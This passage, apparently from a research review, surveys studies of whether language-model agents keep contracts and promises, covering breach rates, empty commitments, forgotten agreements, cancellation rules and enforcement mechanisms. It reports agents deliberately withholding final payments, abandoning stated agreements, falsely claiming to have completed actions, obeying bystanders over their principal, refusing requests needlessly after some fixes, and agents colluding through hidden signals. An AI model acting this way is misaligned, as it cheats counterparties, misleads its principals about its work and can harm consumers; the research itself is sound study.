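Suppose the house builder is resolute and the client can tell before she pays whether he plans to build. She will pay only if he does, so planning to build earns him $20,000 and planning to keep the money earns him nothing. Once he has the $100,000, he could make more by keeping it and not building, but a resolute builder carries out the plan that persuaded her to pay.

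The proof needs three conditions. Both sides must prefer a kept contract to no deal, the side that goes first must prefer no deal to being cheated, and it must know the other side's plan before it accepts. The last is the hardest to meet. The researchers suggest that an agent could learn the plan from the other side's past conduct or by simulating the other agent. Past conduct is little help if an agent can freely change its name, and a simulation requires access to the model and probably to its prompt.

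The first side might cheat too, so an agent that plans to comply whatever happens could be exploited. The researchers therefore extend the argument to show that the best plan is to comply if the other side complies and to stop if it doesn't, provided that stopping hurts the other side enough to make cheating a bad choice. Conditional compliance is then rational for a resolute agent, which is why they treat it as the standard that agents should meet.

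However, the argument does not rule out small breaches. Suppose the builder plans to leave out work that would cost him $10,000 and is worth $15,000 to the client. She would still gain $35,000 from the deal, so she would accept even if she knew his plan. A resolute builder would then plan to leave the work out and make $30,000.

For the same reason, resolute choice often fails to rule out withholding the last payment, which seems to have been GPT-5.6 Sol's most common breach. A caterer that complies makes $49 on average. If it loses about $22 because the customer doesn't make the final payment, it is still $27 better off than with no deal. On these averages, it would accept the contract even if it knew what the customer would do. The caterer also can't deter this breach by threatening to stop delivering, because the deliveries are over. The researchers acknowledge both gaps and conclude that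 outside incentives may still be needed to prevent small or late breaches.

A caterer that expected this could still protect itself during the negotiation by raising its prices or asking for nearly all the money before the last delivery. The customer would then gain less than it hoped and face more risk from the caterer.

### The model, the instruction or the missing court

The prompt partly excuses the agents. It told caterers to "perform the contract in a way that maximizes your profit" and gave customers a similar instruction. This can be read as a request to keep the contract in the most profitable way, as the reference complier does, or as permission to break it whenever that is more profitable. The prompt then says that the agent's priority is its profit or utility, which favours the second reading.

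But the instruction cannot explain everything, because all three models received the same one and behaved very differently. As customers, they could all have withheld the final payment at no cost, but Claude's rate of breach was less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's own tendencies also affect how it behaves when told to maximise profit, as they did in CT-Bench.

Removing the instruction to maximise profit might not solve the problem either. When Yao and colleagues removed it from their hold-up game, the sellers' choices about adapting the product barely changed. The sellers that refused had not promised to adapt anything, so they did not breach a contract. But the result suggests that newer models can act like profit-maximisers in a business setting without being explicitly told to.

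The experiment also leaves out the institutions that usually make people pay their bills. In ContractSim, the only consequence of a breach is that the other side may stop performing, so an agent has nothing to lose by withholding the last payment. A real customer that refused to pay for food it had eaten could expect a demand for the money and perhaps a lawsuit, which would quickly wipe out the $22 its agent saved.

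The prompt ruled out refunds, communication and renegotiation within the game, but it did not rule out courts, which weakens the defence that the models responded sensibly to an unusual situation. People who take over a company's accounts know from law and custom that it has to pay its suppliers, just as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's worker knows to walk around the vase. The models know about contract law too, but many of them didn't act on it until the prompt included a reminder that a breach could have consequences or an instruction to avoid one.

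The agents also had not negotiated the contracts they broke. The prompt told each agent that it had, but the agent had no memory of agreeing, and its partner was a program that never communicated with it. This setup resembles the assigned announcements that Shi and colleagues used. The results therefore don't show whether the rates would be lower for contracts that the agents had negotiated themselves.

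A principal who wants its agent to keep contracts can easily add a sentence to the agent's prompt telling it to. A caterer cannot change or see its customer's prompt, so before it buys the ingredients for the last delivery, it cannot tell whether the customer's principal has asked the agent to honour the contract or only to make as much money as possible.

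## Are broken commitments always a choice?

Most of the payments that agents withheld in ContractSim seem to have been deliberate breaches. But an agent can also break an agreement without deciding to. It may have promised something it had no means of doing, lost track of the agreement before it acted, or wrongly believed that someone had cancelled it. The other party loses just as much in each case, but the remedies differ. A large enough penalty can deter a deliberate breach, but it can't help an agent that lacks the means to do what it promised or has forgotten what it agreed to do.

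### Promises an agent could never keep

Many chatbots run only when a user sends a message. If one says "I'll remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come, because the chatbot won't be running. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues call this an empty commitment, meaning a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

An empty promise is defective from the moment the agent makes it. An observer has to wait to find out whether an agent will break a promise it could keep. But whether a promise is empty depends only on what the agent said and what its operator has set it up to do, so a checker can detect an empty promise from a single reply. Some contract terms have the same defect. In the negotiation on board 24, Red offered to pay a green chip for a move onto a blue square, which no player could do, however honest.

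An agent may be unable to keep a promise for three reasons. It may lack the right tool, such as a way to send the email it promised. It may have no way to run at the time it promised to act. Or it may promise that somebody else will act ("a colleague will call you back") without any means of arranging it. When the models had no tools, promises of this third kind made up 27% of their commitments as customer-support agents, but only about 1% as general assistants. An agent that trades for a principal is more like the support agent, since the principal often has to pay or deliver.

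Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder, a callback or a summary the next morning. The models had either no tools, a few basic tools such as a clock, or those basic tools plus a scheduler, a lasting memory or a way to pass work to human staff. The main test used four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

With no tools and no information about when they would run, these models failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and claimed to have already done something they hadn't, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies, because it usually told users it couldn't do what they asked.

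The researchers tried three fixes on the open models. The table shows the percentage of replies that failed and how often models with a scheduler refused requests they could have carried out.

| Fix | Failed, no tools | Failed, with a scheduler | Refused needlessly, with a scheduler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46 | 15 | 7 |
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or say no | 5 | 10 | 16 |
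| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Telling the models when they run helped only when they had no tools. The instruction prevented more failures, but it also made the models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting the replies worked best, but this corrects only the wording. If a model didn't use the scheduler, the user gets an honest reply but still no reminder.

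The exact failure rates are uncertain. In a sample, human reviewers agreed with only 69% of the failures the automated checker flagged. If the checker was wrong in every disputed case, the main failure rate would fall from 45.9% to about 31.5%. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and the models failed on these more often than on requests from existing collections. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. The models made these promises to users, so the rates could differ in negotiations with other agents.

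### Losing track between talking and acting

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied agreements that agents were able to keep. In its game, two agents share a supply of 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, or the same amounts under other names. Each has $18 to spend and three private projects, such as one that turns one stone and five wood into 9 points. They send up to five messages each and then choose their purchases separately. If together they ask for more of any resource than there is, both score zero for the round.

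Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against themselves and each other. The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with all the information, so failures should not occur because the models couldn't find a good plan.

The paper uses the term agreement abandonment for cases where an agent publicly commits to something specific, then does something materially different without first telling its partner. The commitment can be to take a certain amount or to leave a resource alone. The partner doesn't need to have accepted it, but the statement must have been clear enough to rely on. A judge model found agreement abandonment in 17.1% of all rounds. The rate was 41.7% in rounds where the agents asked for too much and 7.4% in rounds where they reached the best joint result.

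In one round, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner, who agreed. The first agent then bought 2 stone and 10 wood so that it could run its best project twice. Together they had asked for 12 wood, so both scored zero. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia", because the agent worked out its purchase without mentioning the split it had proposed. But it hadn't forgotten the whole conversation, since it assumed that its partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed".

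The label also covers breaches that look deliberate. In another game, an agent complained in its private reasoning that its partner had lied and wrote "I can't trust them". It told the partner it was leaning towards fibre, then bought silicon and quantum, the two resources its partner had said it wanted. Both scored zero in that round too, so a breach that gains the agent nothing isn't necessarily an accident. The prompt may have encouraged some of these breaches, because one of its sample replies included the thought "I should bluff". Yao, Zou and Hawkins leave separating confusion from rational defection to future work.

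One of the three repairs they tried was to show each agent the other's projects from the start, in 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini. Rounds in which the agents had conflicting beliefs about the situation fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the rate at which agents abandoned agreements hardly changed, going from 14.8% to 13.8%. Not knowing what the partner needed was therefore not the main reason these agents abandoned their agreements.

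In a smaller test of the other two repairs, Qwen and Sonnet played scenarios in which their goals strongly conflicted. Telling the agents to describe their projects first reduced the share of rounds with excess demand from 28.7% to 17.5%. Telling them to think about each other's goals reduced the share of rounds with the best joint result from 20.7% to 16.3%. Neither result shows whether the agents kept more of their agreements. Showing each agent the agreed quantities as it makes its purchase would be a more direct repair. The researchers suggest support of this kind but did not test it.

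The 17.1% figure also depends on the judge model's labels for agreement abandonment, which matched human labels fairly well but were checked on only 40 rounds. The three models are much less capable than today's best.

### Who may cancel a promise?

Suppose Alice asks her team's assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Bob, a colleague, then tells it not to book one. Alice is the creditor, in Singh's terms, so she can release the assistant from its promise. Bob can't, unless Alice has asked him to decide or the company's rules allow it. The same goes for Carol, their manager, because her rank doesn't change who the promise was made to.

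The assistant can make the mistake of dropping the promise because Bob told it to, or of booking the room after Alice has cancelled. It could avoid the first mistake by never dropping a promise, or the second by always dropping it, so Wei, Shen and colleagues measured both in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using 1,080 scripted workplace chats for each of six models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each mistake occurred when the assistant had no rule about who could cancel. The first column shows how often it failed to act even though nobody had cancelled.

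| Model | Dropped, nobody cancelled | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped on a bystander's word without asking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 53 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 32 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 0 | 28 |

Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge Alice's cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday") and then book the room a few messages later. It had nothing to gain, which suggests it had forgotten the cancellation. Llama often failed to act whether or not anyone had cancelled, so forgetting probably explains most of its high rate in the last column.

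The larger models kept track better but deferred too readily to whoever spoke. When a colleague directly told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Sol's average in the table is lower because the column also includes hints from colleagues and notices from bots, and in those cases Sol usually checked with Alice. Sol's 17% in the first column comes entirely from a faulty task that asked it to post an announcement but never supplied the text.

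The models handled the reverse case no better, in which Alice cancels and Bob then says to go ahead after all. Five of the six acted on Bob's word 67% to 100% of the time, often before the agenda was final. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so 8% of the time.

### What a written record fixes

A rule that only the requester or someone they name can cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from dropping promises on a bystander's word. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of doing so fell from 64% to 21%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 28% to 1%. But the rule doesn't help a model that forgets a valid cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B still acted after 62% of valid cancellations, and Gemma after 43%.

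The researchers then showed the models a record naming the person each promise was for. With this record, most models obeyed bystanders less often, but Gemma acted after valid cancellations more often (74% of cases, up from 53%). The record still described the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line showing whether she had released the assistant from the promise, Gemma's rate fell to 32%.

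These records came from researchers who knew the right answer. In a more realistic test, five models kept their own ledgers, listing each promise, whom it was made to and whether it was still open. Each model saw its ledger after every new message. The table gives the results as percentages. A chat counts as correct only if the assistant did the right thing and, where necessary, told Alice why it had dropped her request.

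| Model | Acted after a valid cancellation: no ledger → ledger | Bystander's message recorded as a release: ledger → ledger and rule | Correct chats: rule → ledger and rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 6 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 → 4 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 24 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 0 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 83 |

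A ledger solved the memory problem for every model except Llama, which recorded cancellations and then often ignored them. But without a rule, the models also recorded Bob's cancellations as if they counted. Using the ledger and the rule together worked better than using the rule alone, although only GPT-6 Luna's improvement is clearly too large to be due to chance.

Reasoning before answering had a similar effect to the ledger on the two small models tested this way. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting after a valid cancellation fell from 67% to 33%, and Gemma's fell from 53% to 9%. But without a rule, both became more likely to drop a promise because a bystander said so.

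The chats were synthetic, only Alice answered the assistant's questions, and most results come from one run of each chat. Still, the findings suggest that if the parties to a long contract between agents can release each other or change the terms, the record should show what each party owes, which obligations remain open and who closed the others. CT-Bench's record only needs to list what each player owes, because nobody can change the contract during play.

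### What an agent's reasoning can't show

An agent's written reasoning may not show why it breached a contract. Sajja and colleagues found that for some breaches in ContractSim, the reasoning didn't mention the promise or was missing altogether.

Even a clear statement can have more than one explanation. In one exchange that Ufeoshi and colleagues describe, Claude referred to both players' defection as cooperation. It may have mixed up the two options, or it may have been trying to make its choice look better.

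An agent that can still repeat a promise it broke did not necessarily choose to break it. *PM-Bench* (2026), a test by Liu and Gabriel, measures whether an agent acts on a stored intention at the right moment, which is different from being able to recall it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) takes the same distinction from psychology research, which found that people can also remember an intention without carrying it out.

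Some recorded breaches may involve no decision. If an agent's reply in ContractSim is still unreadable or invalid after three attempts, the software enters zero. An agent that meant to pay but kept getting the format wrong would miss its payment and breach the contract.

### A practical test

A better way to find the cause is to replay the same situation, changing one thing at a time. Suppose a customer's agent has not made its final payment to a caterer.

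When an agent misses a payment, the first step is to check whether it could have paid. When it signed, did it have a way to send money, and would it still be running when the payment fell due? Did it have enough money left by then? ContractSim's conditional complier can help answer the last question. It never breached first as a customer, so the contracts did not force the models to miss their payments. It occasionally breached as a caterer, so a few of the models' breaches in that role may have been unavoidable.

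If the agent could have paid, the tester can next replay the decision with an added neutral line stating the amount due and that nobody has cancelled the debt. If the agent now pays, it had probably lost track of the debt. If it still doesn't pay, the tester can keep that line and add a consequence, such as losing the next contract. If the agent pays only then, it was probably choosing not to pay before.

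| Cause | What the test shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Nothing the agent could do would keep the promise | Check promises before they go out, then supply what is missing or change the promise |
| Lost track | The agent complies once it sees what it still owes | Keep an up-to-date record, with a rule about who can change it |
| Deliberate breach | The agent can comply and sees what it owes, but complies only when the consequences or instructions change | Make breach costly, or instruct the agent to comply |

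ContractSim offers partial evidence for the last step. Breaches fell sharply when Sajja and colleagues told agents that they could lose future contracts if they committed a violation. A reminder that a contract existed probably wasn't enough to explain the improvement, because an instruction to plan ahead began with the same words as this warning, "CONTRACT PERFORMANCE", and had no significant effect. However, neither instruction restated the amount due.

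None of these studies applied all three steps to the same breaches. The reminder in the second step can also suggest that somebody is checking, so an agent that had meant to withhold the money might pay. Testers could compare the result with that of a reminder about something irrelevant, such as the date of the next delivery. Even then, repeated trials would show how often each cause occurs under those conditions but would not prove what caused the original breach.

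A caterer usually can't replay the decisions of its customer's agent, so it would have to rely on the customer's explanation for a broken commitment. If forgetting brought a lighter penalty than cheating, the customer would have a reason to say that its agent forgot. The caterer may therefore prefer a penalty that applies whatever the cause. That would also give the customer a reason to improve the agent's memory and provide any tool it lacks.

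## What makes agents keep their agreements?

Sajja and colleagues found that an instruction in an agent's prompt can prevent most breaches. But only the agent's principal can add such an instruction, so the other party needs a remedy that works whatever the prompt contains. Some remedies give the agent no choice about complying, while others make a breach unprofitable.

| Remedy | How it works | What it needs |
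|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | Software carries out the terms, so the agent can't refuse | Terms that software can check, and control over the money or goods |
| Payments for actions | Agents receive or pay an agreed sum for each action | Visible actions, and money the agents can't withhold |
| Penalties | A breach costs more than it gains | Someone to detect the breach, and an offender with enough to lose |
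| Repeated dealing | The victim stops dealing with the offender | A good chance of meeting the same partner again |
| Reputation | Other partners avoid the offender | A lasting identity and honest records |
| Mediator | Both sides let a third party choose for them | A third party that both trust and that can act for both |

### Holding the money until the work is done

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a strict form of automatic execution. A client and a provider sign the same formal contract, and a third party they both trust runs a checkpoint called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action is within the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. This check doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so the guarantee covers malicious agents too.

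The Airlock can also hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client again. In the earlier example, the builder could no longer take $100,000 and build nothing, and the client could not refuse to pay for a finished house. But the builder, who wanted the money in advance, would have to fund the $80,000 in building costs himself. Somebody would also have to write a formal test for a finished house. Such tests are much easier to write for payments, bookings and access to documents, which recur so often that people can reuse the same contract modules.

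Some automatic controls act too late to prevent the first violation. Ye and Tan point out that software receives the count of tokens a model has used only after the model finishes its reply, so it can block the next reply but not the one that went over the budget.

An agent facing a penalty can still choose to break the agreement, so the penalty's size and likelihood both matter. If a certain penalty must be $80,000 to deter the builder, one he has only a 50% chance of facing must be $160,000. A builder who owns $120,000 can't pay that much, and a disposable agent may have nothing to lose. A deposit paid in advance avoids this problem, but it ties up money that an honest agent could have used.

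### Four dilemmas and six models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared contracts, mediation, repetition and reputation in *CoopEval*, testing each with the same models on the same four social dilemmas.

| Game | What the players choose | Each player's points if all cooperate | Each player's points if none do |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 2 | 1 |
| Public goods, three players | Put a point into a pool that grows by half before everyone shares it, or keep the point | 1.5 | 1 |
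| Traveller's dilemma | A number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number, but if they differ, the lower player gains 2 and the higher player loses 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Trust game | One player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the proceeds | 10 | 4 |

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times, recording more than 50,000 decisions. With no mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods.

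To form a contract, each agent first proposes a payment for every possible action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. The winning contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that defects against a cooperator normally gets 3 points and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose the contract transfers 2 points to each cooperator from the other player. A lone defector then gets 1 point and the cooperator gets 2. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2. Cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does, while defecting earns 1, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

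In mediation, the agents propose and vote on plans for a mediator that can play on their behalf. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under this plan, a player that delegates can't be exploited, and a player that stays out gets at most 1 point instead of 2.

A mediator can help two agents cooperate when separate promises can't. A conditional commitment, such as "I will cooperate if you do", can also work, but *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code to make one. With a mediator, they only need to see the mediator's plan.

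Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player gets a new partner every round. The simpler version of reputation shows players their partner's own recent rounds. The fuller version also shows what that partner's earlier partners had done, and what those players' own earlier partners had done.

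The table gives the average scores on a scale where 0 is what players get if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they get if everyone does. The scores for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
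| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |

Contracts did best on average, largely because they worked in all four games. Repetition and mediation both did slightly better in the trust game. The researchers also tested the stag hunt, in which cooperating is already each player's best choice if the other cooperates. Contracts came last of the five mechanisms in this game, averaging 4.3 points out of 5, compared with nearly 5 for simple reputation and 3.7 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with contracts here, and the researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

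These results show how well models design contracts, choose between them and respond to the new payoffs, but not whether they keep their promises. Once everyone has signed, the game makes the payments itself, so a player that defects can't avoid paying. Qwen3-30B averaged 0.778 with contracts here, although a version of the same model broke 94% of its voluntary promises in CT-Bench.

### Why equal theory gave unequal results

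Tewolde and colleagues prove a result for any game in which players move once, at the same time. If some outcome is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria, contracts or mediation allow the players to reach that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same is true of repetition and the fuller version of reputation, provided that another round is likely enough. For the simpler version of reputation, they prove only that the payoffs can be reached in a Nash equilibrium, which may rely on threats that players would not want to carry out.

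In the proof, everyone follows the cooperative plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone switches to the worse equilibrium. The contract in the proof pays each cooperating player more than it could gain by defecting, as in the example with 2 points.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but players may not find it. They can also stay in a bad equilibrium, where everyone rejects the contract and defects. Haupt and colleagues' theorem for a single proposer rules out this bad equilibrium.

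In an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for models to understand. A contract states the new payoffs directly, and with a mediator, an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, judge its partner from it and decide how to respond.

The models' behaviour supports this explanation. In their reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases under the reputation mechanism, far more often than under the other mechanisms. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which gives a player little reason to build a good record. Showing them more history made matters worse.

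The voting procedure gave contracts and mediation a further advantage, because the group needed only one good proposal, whereas under repetition and reputation each agent had to find a good strategy on its own. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts did better than mediation partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the mediator's plan was good.

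The ranking therefore applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. Tewolde points out that the agents had no way to agree on what counted as good or bad conduct in each other's histories. A reputation system with a clear shared rule might have done much better.

Simpler terms also helped in an earlier experiment. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents choose the size of a payment in a contract whose other terms were fixed. Code then made the transfers. Total rewards rose from 20 to 60 in a prisoner's dilemma, from 60 to 84 in a public goods game, and from 10.3 to 13.7 in Harvest, where players pick apples that grow back faster near other apples. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. The tests were small, with five or ten runs of each game.

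Models that play poorly matter less if people stop using them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more points became more common. The average score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts, but fell to 0.021 with no mechanism. They could not run this simulation for reputation. The result suggests that competition between models can favour cooperation when the rules reward it, though the simulation assumes that people choose models by their scores in these games.

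### How likely must another game be?

CT-Bench players meet only once. Suppose instead that two players keep meeting on mutually dependent boards, and that after each game there is a probability δ of another. A player that always honours its promises scores 70 per game, or 70/(1 − δ) in total on average. A player that accepts help and then refuses to give any scores 80 once. If its partner never helps it again, it scores 0 in every later game. Honouring the promise is at least as good when

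70/(1 − δ) ≥ 80, which means δ ≥ 1/8.

A 12.5% chance of another game is therefore enough. This assumes that the partner keeps its own promises, notices the breach and never forgives it. The later games must have the same payoffs, and neither player can know in advance which game will be the last. The player must also care about its total score and be unable to find a new partner or return under a new name.

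The same calculation works for other cases:

δ ≥ (score from a breach − score from honouring) / (score from a breach − score per game afterwards)

The score an agent can get alone makes a large difference. In one deal on an asymmetric board, Blue pays for three of Red's moves and Red pays for one of Blue's. Red scores 80 if it honours the deal and 85 if it refuses to pay after receiving Blue's help. But Red can always score 70 alone, so it loses much less if Blue stops cooperating. The chance of another game needed to make honouring the deal worthwhile for Red therefore rises to 1/3.

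A temporary punishment can also be enough. On the mutually dependent boards, a partner that refused to help for just one game would deter a breach if the chance of another game were at least 1/7.

Language models don't follow these thresholds closely. If players never forgive a defection, the formula gives a threshold of 1/2 for the prisoner's dilemma and public goods, 1/4 for the traveller's dilemma and 5/8 for the trust game. The 80% chance in *CoopEval* is above all of them. Yet repetition worked best in the trust game, which has the highest threshold, and much less well in the traveller's dilemma, which has the lowest. The threshold shows when cooperation can survive among players that reason well, but in the traveller's dilemma the models also had to realise that naming a high number was worth the risk.

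### Paying to leave

Strict enforcement can keep people in a deal that no longer makes sense. Suppose that after the client has hired the builder, someone else offers him $160,000 for a house that would also cost him $80,000 to build. He has time to build only one. The client could hire another builder for $115,000. If the contract lets the builder leave by returning her money and paying her $30,000, both of them gain:

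| Outcome (gains in thousands of dollars) | Client | Builder | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| He builds her house | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| He pays $30,000 to leave | 65 | 50 | 115 |

Any exit price between $15,000 and $60,000 would leave both the builder and the client better off. Without one, he could still ask her to release him, but she could demand almost all of his extra profit in return.

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed that automated agents use contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other an amount fixed in advance. They saw these as an alternative to contingency clauses, which require the parties to foresee every important event and give a party a reason to lie about events that only it can observe. With an exit price, nobody has to verify why a party left.

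They also show that an exit price can make a deal possible where no fully binding contract would suit both sides. In their example, a buyer needs a job done and may later find someone who will do it for a price between 0 and 100. A seller may later receive an offer between 0 and 110. Every price within each range is equally likely, so if they wait, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the seller expects to earn 55. No binding price works, because the buyer won't pay more than 50 and the seller won't accept less than 55.

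Now suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and the buyer can leave by paying 30 or the seller by paying 20. The buyer leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, and the seller leaves if it gets an offer above about 87. The buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the seller's expected income rises to about 61.7, so both prefer this contract to waiting.

Leaving costs the seller 20, so any offer above 72.5 pays it more than carrying out the contract. But the seller has to decide first, and there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will leave and pay it 30. The seller therefore turns down offers between 72.5 and 87 in the hope that the buyer will leave, which is a weakness of the arrangement. Sandholm and Lesser prove that exit prices can benefit both sides despite this kind of waiting. In later experiments, An and Lesser found that agents achieved higher joint payoffs when they negotiated the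 exit prices themselves than when someone else set them.

In CT-Bench, a giver that runs out of the chips it owes scores zero. It has no option to leave the agreement by compensating its partner, and the penalty itself gives the partner nothing. Sometimes the partner could still finish by a longer route, using three more of its own chips and losing 15 points. A transfer of 15 points would then fully compensate the partner, while the zero score could wipe out 70 points or more. The harsh penalty does give agents a reason to keep enough chips in reserve. Wyse and colleagues leave other penalties for future work, so nobody knows whether a milder one would work as well.

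### Agents that punish a breach

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied broken agreements before language-model agents were common. Their 2022 paper, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to make progress. The agents had learned from human games and then by trial and error. They could make only fixed types of agreement, such as a promise not to attack each other on the next turn.

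When the agents had to keep their agreements, those that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. The researchers then added agents that could break agreements. The more sophisticated of these assumed its partner would comply and chose its best move in response. It won two to three times as often as agents that always complied.

The researchers tried two defences. One type of agent stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement with it. The other, called a sanctioning agent, also spent the rest of the game trying to lower that player's chance of winning, and gave this the same weight as raising its own chance. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and sanctioning reduced it further. When most players were sanctioning agents, those that routinely broke agreements won less often than the others.

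An agent could do slightly better by breaking agreements selectively. The researchers tuned one to play against six sanctioning agents. It broke an agreement only when the immediate gain was large and the other players had become too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. Its breaches usually came late in the game, around turn 82 of 101 in one version. GPT-5.6 Sol's missed final payments in ContractSim seem to fit the same pattern.

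Punishing an offender can hurt an agent's own chances of winning, since the moves that harm the offender may not be the agent's best moves, so each agent has a reason to leave punishment to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to stable, because its members could gain by no longer punishing offenders. They suggest that repeated games, reputation or something like a court might be needed as well. The researchers had programmed their agents to punish breaches, so the experiment doesn't show that language models would do so by themselves.

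### Who bears the cost of enforcement?

Enforcement can hurt an agent that signs a bad contract. The agent could break a non-binding agreement, but it can't escape automatic payments. In the public goods game in *CoopEval*, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but the contract payments clearly moved points from some players to others. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

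A contract can also hurt people who never signed it. Suppose two caterers share ten orders a week equally, and each order costs them $80 to fill. Competition keeps the price at $90, so each makes $50 a week. If they agree to charge $120, each makes $200. Either could then cut its price to $119, win all ten orders and make $390, which is why such agreements often break down. A binding contract with a penalty above $190 would remove that temptation. Together the caterers would then make $300 a week more than they did under competition, all of it paid by their customers.

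The caterers' contract is a success by the measure that most of these experiments use, because it raises the joint score of the parties who signed it. The traveller's dilemma illustrates the problem. Tewolde and colleagues describe its players as two sellers who set prices, and the cooperative outcome is for both to charge the most. The models saw only abstract numbers, so they weren't knowingly fixing prices, but a mechanism that helps players reach that outcome could also help real sellers overcharge.

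*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. It notes that pricing agents built on language models can arrive at prices above the competitive level on their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agents: those that openly discuss a strategy, those that hide signals in ordinary messages, and those that never communicate but learn to coordinate by watching each other. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language-model agents colluded when they had the incentive or a suitable channel.

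The prospect of future business, which gives an honest supplier a reason to deliver, may also let the caterers keep prices high without a contract. If each responds to a price cut by returning to $90 for good, then by the formula for repeated games neither gains by undercutting the other as long as the chance of another week is at least 56%.

Leaving agents out of a contract can also change how they behave. In one version of Harvest, Yan and colleagues let only half the players make contracts. Those players collected more apples than the rest, who responded by picking every apple they could reach. The total was 11.8, which falls between the 10.3 reached when nobody could make contracts and the 13.7 reached when everyone could.

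Tewolde lists as an open question whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without also making harmful collusion easier. A test of enforcement should therefore measure how the agreement affects everyone, including customers and competitors.

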